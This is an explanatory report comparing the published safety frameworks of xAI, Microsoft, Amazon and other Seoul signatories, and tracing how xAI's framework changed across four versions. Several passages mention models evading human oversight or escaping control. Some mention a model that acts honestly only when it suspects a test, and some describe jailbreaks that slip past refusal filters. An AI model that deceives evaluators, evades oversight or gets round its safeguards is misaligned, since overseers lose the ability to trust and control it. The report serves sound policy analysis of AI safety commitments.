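# Safety Frameworks of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Other Western Signatories of the Seoul Commitments

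## What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted as a follow-up to the first global AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles such risks, before the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK government published the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024 and added new names to it on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese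 companies MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

Thirteen of the twenty signatories are Western. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, and outside assessors usually compare the other companies with them. Excluding these three and Meta leaves nine companies: xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Mistral, IBM and Inflection. Their frameworks are generally lighter. This may be proportionate, since a company whose models can do less harm may reasonably take fewer precautions, or the companies may have done as little as the wording of their promises allows.

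### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

The commitments define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one in the summer of 2026. A chess engine, however strong, is not a frontier model, because it only plays chess.

A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from frontier AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, before the Seoul summit, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, so its report is good evidence of how developers understand their frameworks but weaker evidence of whether the frameworks work.

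Most of the reasoning in a framework has an "if-then" structure. For example, if a new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, then the company doesn't release it to the public until it has shown that its defences hold. The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must take extra precautions or halt. The "then" half consists of safeguards, which lower the risk. A company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the requests that reach it, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). Developers must then judge whether the model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. They mostly express that judgement in words. Nuclear engineers can use past failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers rely on expert opinion, as the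 Frontier Model Forum concedes.

Frameworks cover only a narrow band of harms. The forum's members look for very large risks that an AI model makes materially worse, that have a credible path to happening, and that could be sudden or irreversible. Very large means severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The three recurring areas are cyberattacks, AI systems acting autonomously against human intentions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A typical framework would cover a model that helps someone choose and grow a dangerous pathogen, which is a CBRN risk, but not a chatbot that often insults its users.

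A developer can test whether a model adds to the danger by running an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. For example, one group of biology students might plan a laboratory procedure using the model and the internet, while another group uses only the internet. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

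How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on which tools the control group has. Developers can fix the baseline, for instance at the tools that existed in 2023, or let it move and measure only what their model adds to the tools already available. Amazon and Microsoft both use the moving baseline, according to the forum. This suits a company that trails the leaders, because stronger models already on sale count as existing tools, so its own model adds little. The forum acknowledges the drawback, which it calls "risk creep": many models can each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together raise the danger considerably.

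A model card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. It might record what share of requests for help with weapons the model refused. The model card is the main public evidence that a company followed the rules in its framework.

### The eight paragraphs

The commitments are about two pages long. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, on risk management, accountability and transparency.

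In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

In Paragraph II, the central part of the document, companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to checking whether a model has crossed one and how close it is to doing so. They should take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including the government of the country where they are headquartered, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note on definitions allows thresholds based on capabilities, estimates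 of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. This condition is especially useful to critics because a threshold that nobody can test doesn't meet it.

Paragraph III has the companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Paragraph IV has them set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. They may continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest sentence in the commitments, though each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is too high.

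The other paragraphs are about upkeep and disclosure:

- V: keep investing in better assessments, thresholds and safeguards, and monitor whether the existing ones are adequate.
- VI: keep the promises in I–V, by reviewing internal governance and by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
- VII: be open with the public about how all this is going, except where disclosure would raise risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.
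- VIII: explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The companies also affirmed a list of good practices that appears before the numbered paragraphs. These include having people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do, which is roughly what a model card covers. The companies may change their approach over time, provided they announce the changes and give reasons.

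### What the companies were left to decide

The commitments don't specify a framework's length or form, a minimum number of thresholds, or a list of risks that every framework must cover. They also don't define "severe risks", although the whole document depends on the term. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds either. Governments hoped to fill some of this gap. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* recounts that, at the end of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union set themselves the aim of developing shared thresholds. They also gave examples of severe risk: a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or one that can evade human oversight. Because those examples are in the governments' statement, a company could ignore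 the risk of a model evading oversight without breaking its own commitments.

Paragraph VIII makes outside review optional. It requires only an explanation, so a company can satisfy it by writing that no outsider is involved. The commitments also set no penalty for publishing a framework late, writing a thin one or breaking it. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about mandatory rules, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. Four large developers had already agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Critics quoted in coverage of Seoul, such as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, doubted that voluntary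 rules would be strict enough to change much.

The least obvious gap is in the definition of frontier AI. The commitments apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match the most advanced models in existence. A company that falls behind can therefore argue that it has no frontier model and so has nothing to assess. The wording supports this argument. But a model that trails the leaders of late 2026 by half a year is far more capable than anything the signatories had in mind when they signed in 2024, and the existence of better models does not reduce the harm it could do.

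Read strictly, the commitments still require a framework to contain at least one threshold that someone could test, with a reason for it and an example of what would cross it. The framework also has to describe the safeguards, the procedure when a model reaches the threshold, and the point at which the company would stop. It has to be clear who in the company is responsible and what part outsiders play, even if they play none. A careful author could do all of this in a few pages, so a missing item is stronger evidence against a framework than brevity alone.

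### The nine companies in late 2026

xAI is the one company of the nine that competes at the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it makes the Grok models and the chatbot of the same name. It has changed its name twice in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the first change to July, when xAI became SpaceXAI in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In October Musk said that the unit would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By 30 November it was announcing products under that name, as Faisal reported in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026). The name on the Seoul list is xAI, and it serves here for every period.

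In August 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and trailed only two Anthropic models, which scored 63 and 62. Grok 4.7 followed in September, as Deutscher reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). Given Grok 4.6's score, xAI cannot argue that its models are too weak to need a full framework. xAI is not a cloud host like Amazon and Microsoft, though its coding application, Grok Build, lets users run other developers' models.

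The other eight are harder to rank. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed six developers with a model above 50 on the index, and xAI was the only one of the nine on that list. Google was missing too, so absence is weak evidence that a company is far behind.

Amazon both hosts and develops AI models. Its cloud service Bedrock offers customers other developers' models, including Anthropic's. Amazon also trains its own, including the Nova family and the newer Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Raschka calculated that Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, based on how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. That is a short lag for a company that bases its case for lighter precautions on its distance from the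 frontier. Open weights also limit the safeguards Amazon can use, because it cannot filter requests to a copy of Ergo running on someone else's computer.

Microsoft hosts models on a similar scale. Its Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's models and many others, so much of the risk in Microsoft's business comes from models that other companies built and tested. Microsoft also trains its own models, including the small Phi models and the larger MAI series.

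Nvidia is best known for the chips that most AI models run on. It also builds the Nemotron models, which it releases with much of their training data, as Lambert noted in *Open Language Models* (2026), a Harvard lecture. Nvidia also distributes other developers' models, packaged to run on its hardware. IBM makes Granite, a family of mostly small open-weight models for business use, and hosts other companies' models on its watsonx platform.

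Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, are specialist developers that sell mainly to businesses and governments. Mistral has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to use. Magic is a small San Francisco company that set out to automate software engineering, using models that can take in very large amounts of code at once.

Inflection was an unusual signatory because, when it signed the commitments in May 2024, most of the people who had built its models already worked for another signatory, Microsoft. Inflection had built a chatbot called Pi, but it turned to selling AI to businesses after Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff that March.

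## Who published by February 2025, and who did not

Six of the nine companies have published a safety framework. At least three did so on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, or in the last days before it. Mistral and Inflection had published none by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM published a summary of how it already governed AI, which METR does not count as a framework.

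Some of the publication dates have to be inferred. The only entry in the change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is for 8 February 2025. Amazon did not date its framework, but the file name contains "2-7 final 2-9", which looks like 7 and 9 February. Amazon researchers Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company released it as part of the Paris summit. xAI (2025) put 10 February in its file name and marked every page "draft".

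The evidence for when Cohere, Magic and Nvidia published is weaker. All three appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which came out that March and lists twelve frameworks. The list seems to be in order of publication, since every known date fits. If so, Magic published fourth, after the leading three and before the companies that published in February, Cohere published no later than Microsoft, and Nvidia published on or after 10 February. The file name of Cohere's framework also includes "february-2025".

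| Company | Document | First published | Form and length | Status | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | *AGI Readiness Policy* | Before February 2025 (inferred from METR's order) | Web page | Final | No revision listed by December 2025 |
| Cohere | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* | February 2025, probably by the 8th | PDF | Final | No revision listed by December 2025 |
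| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework* | 8 February 2025 | PDF, 14 pages | Final | February 2026, 15 pages |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | About 9 February 2025 | PDF, 5 pages and an appendix | Final | No revision listed by December 2025 |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* | 10 February 2025 | PDF, 8 pages | Draft | 30 June 2026, under a new title |
| Nvidia | *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* | By March 2025, probably on or after 10 February | PDF | Final | No revision listed by December 2025 |
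| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance | By March 2025 | Blog post | Not a framework, by METR's count | – |
| Mistral | None by December 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Inflection | None by December 2025 | – | – | – | – |

The two latest versions in the table are from 2026. Microsoft ties its revision to new rules in the European Union, California and New York in the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). xAI (2026) renamed its document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and borrowed much of its vocabulary from the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with European law.

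### What counts as on time

The signatories promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that graded them, took 10 February as the deadline. Microsoft and Amazon published a day or two before the deadline, almost nine months after making the commitment. xAI's document is dated the first day of the summit, so xAI met the deadline only if that counts as publishing before the summit.

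More seriously, xAI wrote that the draft would apply to future models "not currently in development", so it covered none of the models the company was then selling or training. METR still includes it among the twelve. A stricter count would treat xAI as late, because its first version without the draft label, xAI (2025), is from 20 August. That was more than six months after the summit and three months after Dataconomy reported that the company had missed its own deadline for finishing it.

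Nvidia may also have been late, though probably by only days or weeks. The UK government did not add Nvidia to the official list until 7 February, so the company may have had much less time than those that signed in Seoul.

### Sixteen signatories or twenty

Reports on the deadline give different success rates partly because they count different sets of companies. Of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, ten had published a framework by March 2025. Of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published one, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had not. Including these four lowers the share that published only slightly, from 63% to 60% (twelve of twenty), but adds two companies to the list of those that failed. The Midas Project graded only the original sixteen, so its results don't reflect Magic's policy or MiniMax's failure to publish one.

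Ten of the thirteen Western signatories had published safety frameworks by February 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, compared with two of the seven other signatories.

METR's list implies that ten of the original sixteen companies published a framework. The Midas Project also arrived at ten, but it was counting companies that had not fully met the Seoul commitments. Six of those must be the companies with no framework, so the other four, including Meta and xAI, published something and still fell short. The Midas Project's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. These grades are one advocacy group's judgement of quality, whereas METR mostly recorded whether a document existed.

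METR's count of twelve frameworks is generous, judged by what the companies promised. The central paragraph of the commitments requires thresholds, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks were among the three without them. This alone doesn't prove a breach, because the commitments allow other kinds of threshold. But only four of the nine companies covered here (Magic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) had published a framework with capability thresholds, the kind that the leading three established.

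### Did the deadline make a difference?

The summit deadline almost certainly affected when companies published. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still covered twelve. Publication therefore clustered around the summit, and in the nine months after it, none of the remaining signatories produced a framework that METR counted.

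The documents give this reading some support. Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments, and Amazon presents its own as consistent with them. xAI's draft doesn't mention Seoul, so in its case the timing is the only link. Large companies seem to find it easier to finish such documents when a summit is near. Microsoft and Amazon were also among six companies that released safety policies for the Bletchley summit in 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

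It is less clear how many of these frameworks would have existed without the promise. Magic's probably predates the rush by some months, and Magic was not among the original signatories. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where developers were already working on shared practices, and might have published later in 2025 without the promise. The flat count after March suggests that the deadline led willing companies to publish sooner but had little effect on the others once it had passed.

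A framework's publication date doesn't show whether it changed what the company does. Part of Amazon's document, for example, is an appendix on security practices that the company already had, such as background checks and hardware tokens for logging in. Describing these practices is useful to outsiders, but it doesn't add a new precaution. Amazon later tested at least two of its models, Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, under its framework and published the results. These tests are better evidence because outsiders can examine what Amazon did.

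Publishing on time does not guarantee a good record. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including xAI, which had produced a document by the first day of the summit, and Mistral, which had not.

### Mistral, Inflection and IBM

Mistral is the hardest of the three to excuse. It signed in May 2024, it was Europe's best-known model developer, and the summit took place in its home city. In December 2025, METR still listed it among the companies without a framework. Neither METR nor The Midas Project reports that the company gave a reason.

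Mistral could have argued publicly that it had no frontier model to assess, which would at least have given outsiders a claim to check against its models' test scores. A company in this position could also have started from METR's draft example, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which is written for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Mistral might have shared a plan privately with the French government, but the commitments let companies withhold only some details of a framework from the public.

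Inflection's failure to publish is easier to explain, although METR records no reason from the company either. Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft when it signed, and it may have stopped developing anything covered by the commitments. In that case, it is unclear why it signed. In the UK government press release that announced the commitments, Reid Hoffman, one of Inflection's founders, called them "a crucial step forward in managing the most severe risks". If the company later decided that the promise no longer applied to it, it could easily have said so in a short public statement.

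IBM responded by posting an account of its "AI safety and governance framework" on its newsroom blog. In March 2025, METR mentioned the post in a footnote as a similar document that IBM had published in response to the Seoul commitments. In its tracker, however, METR describes the post as a summary of IBM's existing governance practices and says that IBM has not published a safety framework for managing severe risks. Ordinary AI governance mostly addresses problems such as biased decisions, leaked data and unreliable answers, so a company can do it well without having a plan for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

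According to METR, IBM's post only summarises practices that the company already had, so it is better seen as a substitute for a framework than as a light one. IBM's Granite models are mostly small, and a long document about catastrophic risks might reasonably have been considered out of proportion to them. But IBM could have published a short framework that named one dangerous ability, explained how the company would notice if a Granite model came close to it, and committed the company to stop at that point.

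### How governments responded

No government is known to have publicly criticised a signatory for missing the deadline. In February 2025 The Midas Project argued that governments have a critical role in making sure companies don't profit from safety promises they fail to keep. Neither The Midas Project nor Wilhelm (2025), who reviewed the commitments in *AI Policy Corner* that April, mentions any official action against the companies that published nothing.

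In November 2024, the UK government held a day-and-a-half conference in San Francisco, with workshops on how developers could put their Seoul commitments into practice. Companies then had less than three months to finish their frameworks.

The politics had changed by the time the frameworks were due. Wilhelm noted that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, which disappointed some civil-society groups and left the future of the commitments uncertain. Non-profits were left to check which companies had published frameworks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites a civil-society tracker when it describes the deadline. The British government's page on the commitments lists no update after the new signatories were added three days before the deadline.

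## xAI's framework in its successive versions

xAI has published four main versions of its safety framework: a draft in February 2025, a finished version dated 20 August, a revision dated 30 December, and a rewritten text that took effect on 30 June 2026. The first three share much of their wording. In the fourth, xAI described its procedures far more fully but removed the only two numerical tests that a model had to pass before release.

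### The draft of February 2025

The draft covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and every later version kept both. Malicious use means that somebody uses a model to do harm. Here xAI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure that might kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

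For both risks, xAI listed benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but left the thresholds open, writing "X%" with an example. The example for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, was 15%. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and the best language model of January 2025 had scored 35.4%. xAI listed an existing model's score for four of the benchmarks, and its example threshold was below that score in all four cases.

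How strict these example thresholds are depends on whether xAI planned to test Grok with its safeguards switched on. A model can do badly on a virology test because it knows little virology or because its safeguards block the answers. In the second case, a low score is weaker evidence of safety, since a filter that catches plainly worded test questions may miss a reworded request from a determined user. The draft left xAI's plan unclear, but it probably meant to test with safeguards on, because it wrote that safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds.

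For loss of control, xAI's main example of a limit was a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. xAI also proposed limits on how strongly a model could prefer gaining power or spreading similar AIs, and a minimum score for the model's willingness to have its values changed. It admitted that its plans for this risk were "not yet fully developed".

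The draft was a plan for writing a framework. xAI left the choice of benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use to a later version and promised an update within three months. The one notable change in a second draft, from later in February, allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. This exception makes sense for facts that are in any encyclopedia, since blocking them protects nobody, but a model can also gather scattered public facts and put them in order, which xAI itself later listed as one of the ways AI could speed up weapons development.

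The three-month deadline passed on 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that no update had appeared, and *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported this in TechCrunch on 13 May. xAI did not explain the delay in the finished version.

### August 2025: two numerical criteria

In August, xAI extended the framework to the models it was already selling and set two risk acceptance criteria, tests that a model must pass before release.

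One criterion covers biological and chemical weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to write an internal set of harmless and restricted questions. A model passes if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

The main safeguard behind this number is a set of AI filters that monitor conversations for five "critical steps" towards such a weapon, which are broadly planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding the relevant theory, and laboratory methods. When a filter detects one, the user gets a short refusal. The reasoning is that an attacker has to get through several difficult stages, so withholding help at any of them can slow the attempt. xAI identified the steps with SecureBio, two other research organisations and NIST, the US standards agency. Because the topics are narrow, the filters should not block most ordinary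 biology questions.

The 1-in-20 figure is hard to interpret, however, because xAI did not specify whether the test would include jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A few weeks later, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* raised this problem and argued that xAI should have had people try to break the safeguards as real users would, because anyone who finds one reliable trick can use it every time. Outsiders also can't check the figure without the test questions.

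xAI treated cyberattacks differently. It relied on what it called its basic refusal policy, under which it trains and instructs its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. It gave two reasons. Outside testers had found that its models were still worse than a human professional at realistic attacks that chain many exploits together, and xAI had not yet identified steps that it could block as it did in biology. Such steps are hard to find, because a company checking its own network does much of the same work as an attacker. But the policy gives little protection against an attacker who hides their intent, so it was reasonable only while the models remained fairly weak.

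xAI set no criterion for nuclear and radiological weapons. It argued that its models had not learned any secret nuclear information and that governments tightly control the materials. AI Lab Watch accepted that the risk was probably low at the time but objected that the same argument would apply to any future model, however capable.

The other criterion is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. In an example that AI Lab Watch quotes from the dataset, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

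This was xAI's only numerical test for loss of control, and a poor one. As AI Lab Watch pointed out, MASK mostly measures whether a model will mislead people when its instructions push it to. The more serious danger is a model that pursues its own aims and behaves honestly whenever it suspects a test. xAI acknowledged in the same document that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The limit is also lax, since evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. A model could therefore pass while lying 49% of the time and being honest much less than half the time.

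Still, MASK is public, and the limit was numerical. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of The Midas Project recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit, and that outsiders could tell from xAI's own figures.

xAI dropped a good deal from the draft. It still named most of the benchmarks for biology and cyberattacks but no longer gave even example thresholds for them, which AI Lab Watch considered the biggest difference between the two texts. The proposed tests of a model's preferences disappeared too, and so did a promise to have internal and external teams attack the safeguards. xAI also cut a plan for giving AI agents identity tags, and the section numbers in that part of the August text jump from 4 to 6 as a result.

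### December 2025: the same text for California

The December version is largely the August text with additions for the TFAIA, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework. xAI gave the document its current title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and stated that it complies with the law. Both numerical criteria did not change.

The most substantial change was to the definition of a catastrophe. In August, xAI had focused on events that caused more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It now used the law's definition, which covers any single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

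xAI added some procedures as well. The employees responsible for particular risks now had to carry out periodic audits. The company would also look at benchmark results and safeguards before a release, and at risks such as a model evading oversight before using it widely inside the company. The internal review filled a gap. The February draft had mentioned safeguards before broad internal use, but the August version had not, and a model can do damage inside a company before any customer has access to it.

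Other passages show little sign of revision. A footnote and page number from the August version ended up in the middle of the description of a biology benchmark. More seriously, xAI repeated word for word its claim that its "current models" performed below a human professional at cyberattacks in outside tests. By then it had released Grok 4.1, which it listed in a training data disclosure at the end of the same file. xAI may have had the newer model tested too, but it didn't update the sentence or name the testers.

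### June 2026: a new structure from the EU Code

In June 2026, xAI reorganised the framework around the EU Code of Practice. It adopted the Code's term "systemic risk", which roughly means a severe, large-scale risk, and the Code's four main areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Manipulation was new to the framework. xAI defines it as the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that xAI had already tested for this in April. But manipulation is the only one of the framework's four risks without a subsection on how xAI deals with it.

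Under the new procedure, xAI first identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and writes scenarios for them. It then gathers evidence, which can include uplift studies, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. Finally, it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. The company promises to go through the full process at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations after a model update or a serious incident, or when a new use of the model increases the risk.

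xAI changed its position on cyberattacks most of all. It now wrote that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running campaigns. It therefore no longer relied on refusals alone and added filters and monitoring of models in use.

| Version | Added | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Two risk areas; named benchmarks with example thresholds; emergency steps | – | – |
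| 20 August 2025 | Two numerical release criteria; filters for five critical steps; a test for flattery of users | Most named benchmarks; emergency steps, in weaker wording | Example thresholds; tests of a model's preferences; promise of outside attacks on the safeguards |
| 30 December 2025 | California's definition of catastrophic risk; audits; review before wide internal use | Both numerical criteria; named benchmarks | The figure of a hundred deaths |
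| 30 June 2026 | Harmful manipulation; yearly full assessment; more safeguards against cyberattacks; security goal; incident reports to authorities | Refusal training; filters for CBRN topics; limited access for some users | Both numerical criteria; named benchmarks; list of critical steps; section on public transparency |

No later version is known as of early December 2026, although xAI has released Grok 4.7 since then.

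### "Would", "may" and "will"

Small changes in wording affect how much xAI has promised. In the February draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the police if it learned of an imminent catastrophe. It also wrote that it would shut down a system if leaving it running made the catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, and would afterwards review what had gone wrong.

In August, xAI changed all of these to "may". It might call the police if it decided this was warranted, and it might shut the system down. The draft had already let xAI judge whether a shutdown was necessary, which gave it discretion that a company could reasonably want in an emergency. Under the new wording, xAI could conclude that a system was making a catastrophe more likely and still leave it running without breaking its framework.

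The December version has the same wording. In June, xAI wrote that it "will investigate" the causes and effects of an incident, but it kept "may" for the shutdown and a full review afterwards. It no longer mentioned notifying the police, but said it "will provide" incident reports to the authorities where the law requires them.

xAI's wording on security became firmer. In February it intended to protect Grok from theft by determined attackers without state backing, and by August it wrote that it had done so. AI Lab Watch found this implausible and noted that xAI could have asked an auditor to confirm it publicly. In June the company added a promise to maintain a written security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers, but it did not claim that it could already stop them.

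The rule for releasing a model changed the most. Under the February draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" test scores were within the thresholds. In August and December, xAI wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on test scores, although it stated the two numerical criteria elsewhere as plain requirements. In June it wrote that it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This is the firmest sentence in any version, and the only release rule that also applies to development.

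The draft also let xAI release a model despite a bad benchmark result if the expected benefits outweighed the risk. xAI's example was a model that could carry out cyberattacks but would help defenders more than attackers. This is a serious argument, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix their weaknesses. But xAI did not explain how it would weigh the two sides or who would decide, so it could have used this exception to justify breaching almost any threshold.

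In August, xAI changed the example so that only "certain trusted parties" would get the dangerous model. The general sentence before the example still applied to any type of release, so the change was smaller than it looks. xAI kept the clause in December and removed it in June, when it described acceptable risk in terms of the likelihood and scale of harm and the strength of the safeguards. By then, xAI had no published benchmark limits left for the clause to override.

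### Whether the latest version is stronger

The June version is arguably the best of the four. It covers more risks and has a real procedure for assessing them, whereas the earlier versions mostly listed benchmarks and safeguards. It no longer relies on refusals alone to prevent cyberattacks, and it drops the exception for easily available information. The two missing criteria may not matter much, because the MASK limit had little to do with losing control of a model and the other limit came from a test that outsiders couldn't see. A company that judges all the evidence together could easily make better decisions than one that only has to keep a model's lying rate below 50%.

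By contrast, the June version contains nothing that an outsider could use to show that xAI had released a model it should have held back. xAI gave up its two measurable criteria, and the decision now depends on whether xAI itself judges the risk "acceptable". The document mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not define any. xAI had an example to follow for risk tiers, because a template that METR (2025) drew up mainly from the same EU Code has a separate section for them. Such vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and included "acceptable" among its examples of subjective wording.

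xAI also narrowed the conditions for its stronger weapons safeguards. Until June, they applied to any request that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. They now apply to requests that demonstrate an intent to develop, use or spread such weapons. A careful attacker would try to hide that intent. The filters may still catch the request, because they look for topics, but the written commitment is weaker.

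The June text also has no section on public transparency. The earlier versions listed information that xAI might publish, including benchmark results and the share of its code that Grok writes, and promised to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously. The new version mentions "employee escalation" as a way of learning about incidents but promises neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

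SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) states that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry and that Grok 4.6 scores below them. The published framework has no such thresholds. The card reports that the model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test without safeguards. This is far above the draft's example of 15%, so any limit that xAI now applies to this test must be much higher or measure something else. xAI may have set thresholds in an internal document, and regulators may have seen them. The public can't tell whether Grok 4.6 scored below them, or whether xAI chose them before or after it saw the results.

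On balance, the June version describes how to manage risk better than the August version, but it is a weaker public commitment. Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds whose breach someone could assess. The August version did so at least for lying, although its limit was far too lenient. xAI could have kept the June procedure and published better numerical limits.

The company has also never explained why it removed the criteria, although the Seoul signatories agreed to give reasons when they changed their approach. None of the four versions has a change log. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that without one, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise. The Grok 4.6 card does have a change log, which lists corrections to individual test results.

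## What the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks require

Microsoft and Amazon define their capability thresholds in words, by describing what a person could do with a model's help. Until June 2026, xAI instead set a test score that a model had to stay under. Outsiders can't tell from a benchmark result whether a model has crossed one of Microsoft's or Amazon's thresholds, but these thresholds describe the actual danger more directly than a lying rate on MASK does.

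Microsoft and Amazon differ in when they look for dangerous abilities and when they have to act on them. Microsoft first screens a model's general ability and investigates dangerous abilities only if the screening gives it reason to. It then rates the model on a four-level scale. Amazon tests its frontier models for dangerous abilities directly, but it sets only one threshold for each ability, and sets it high.

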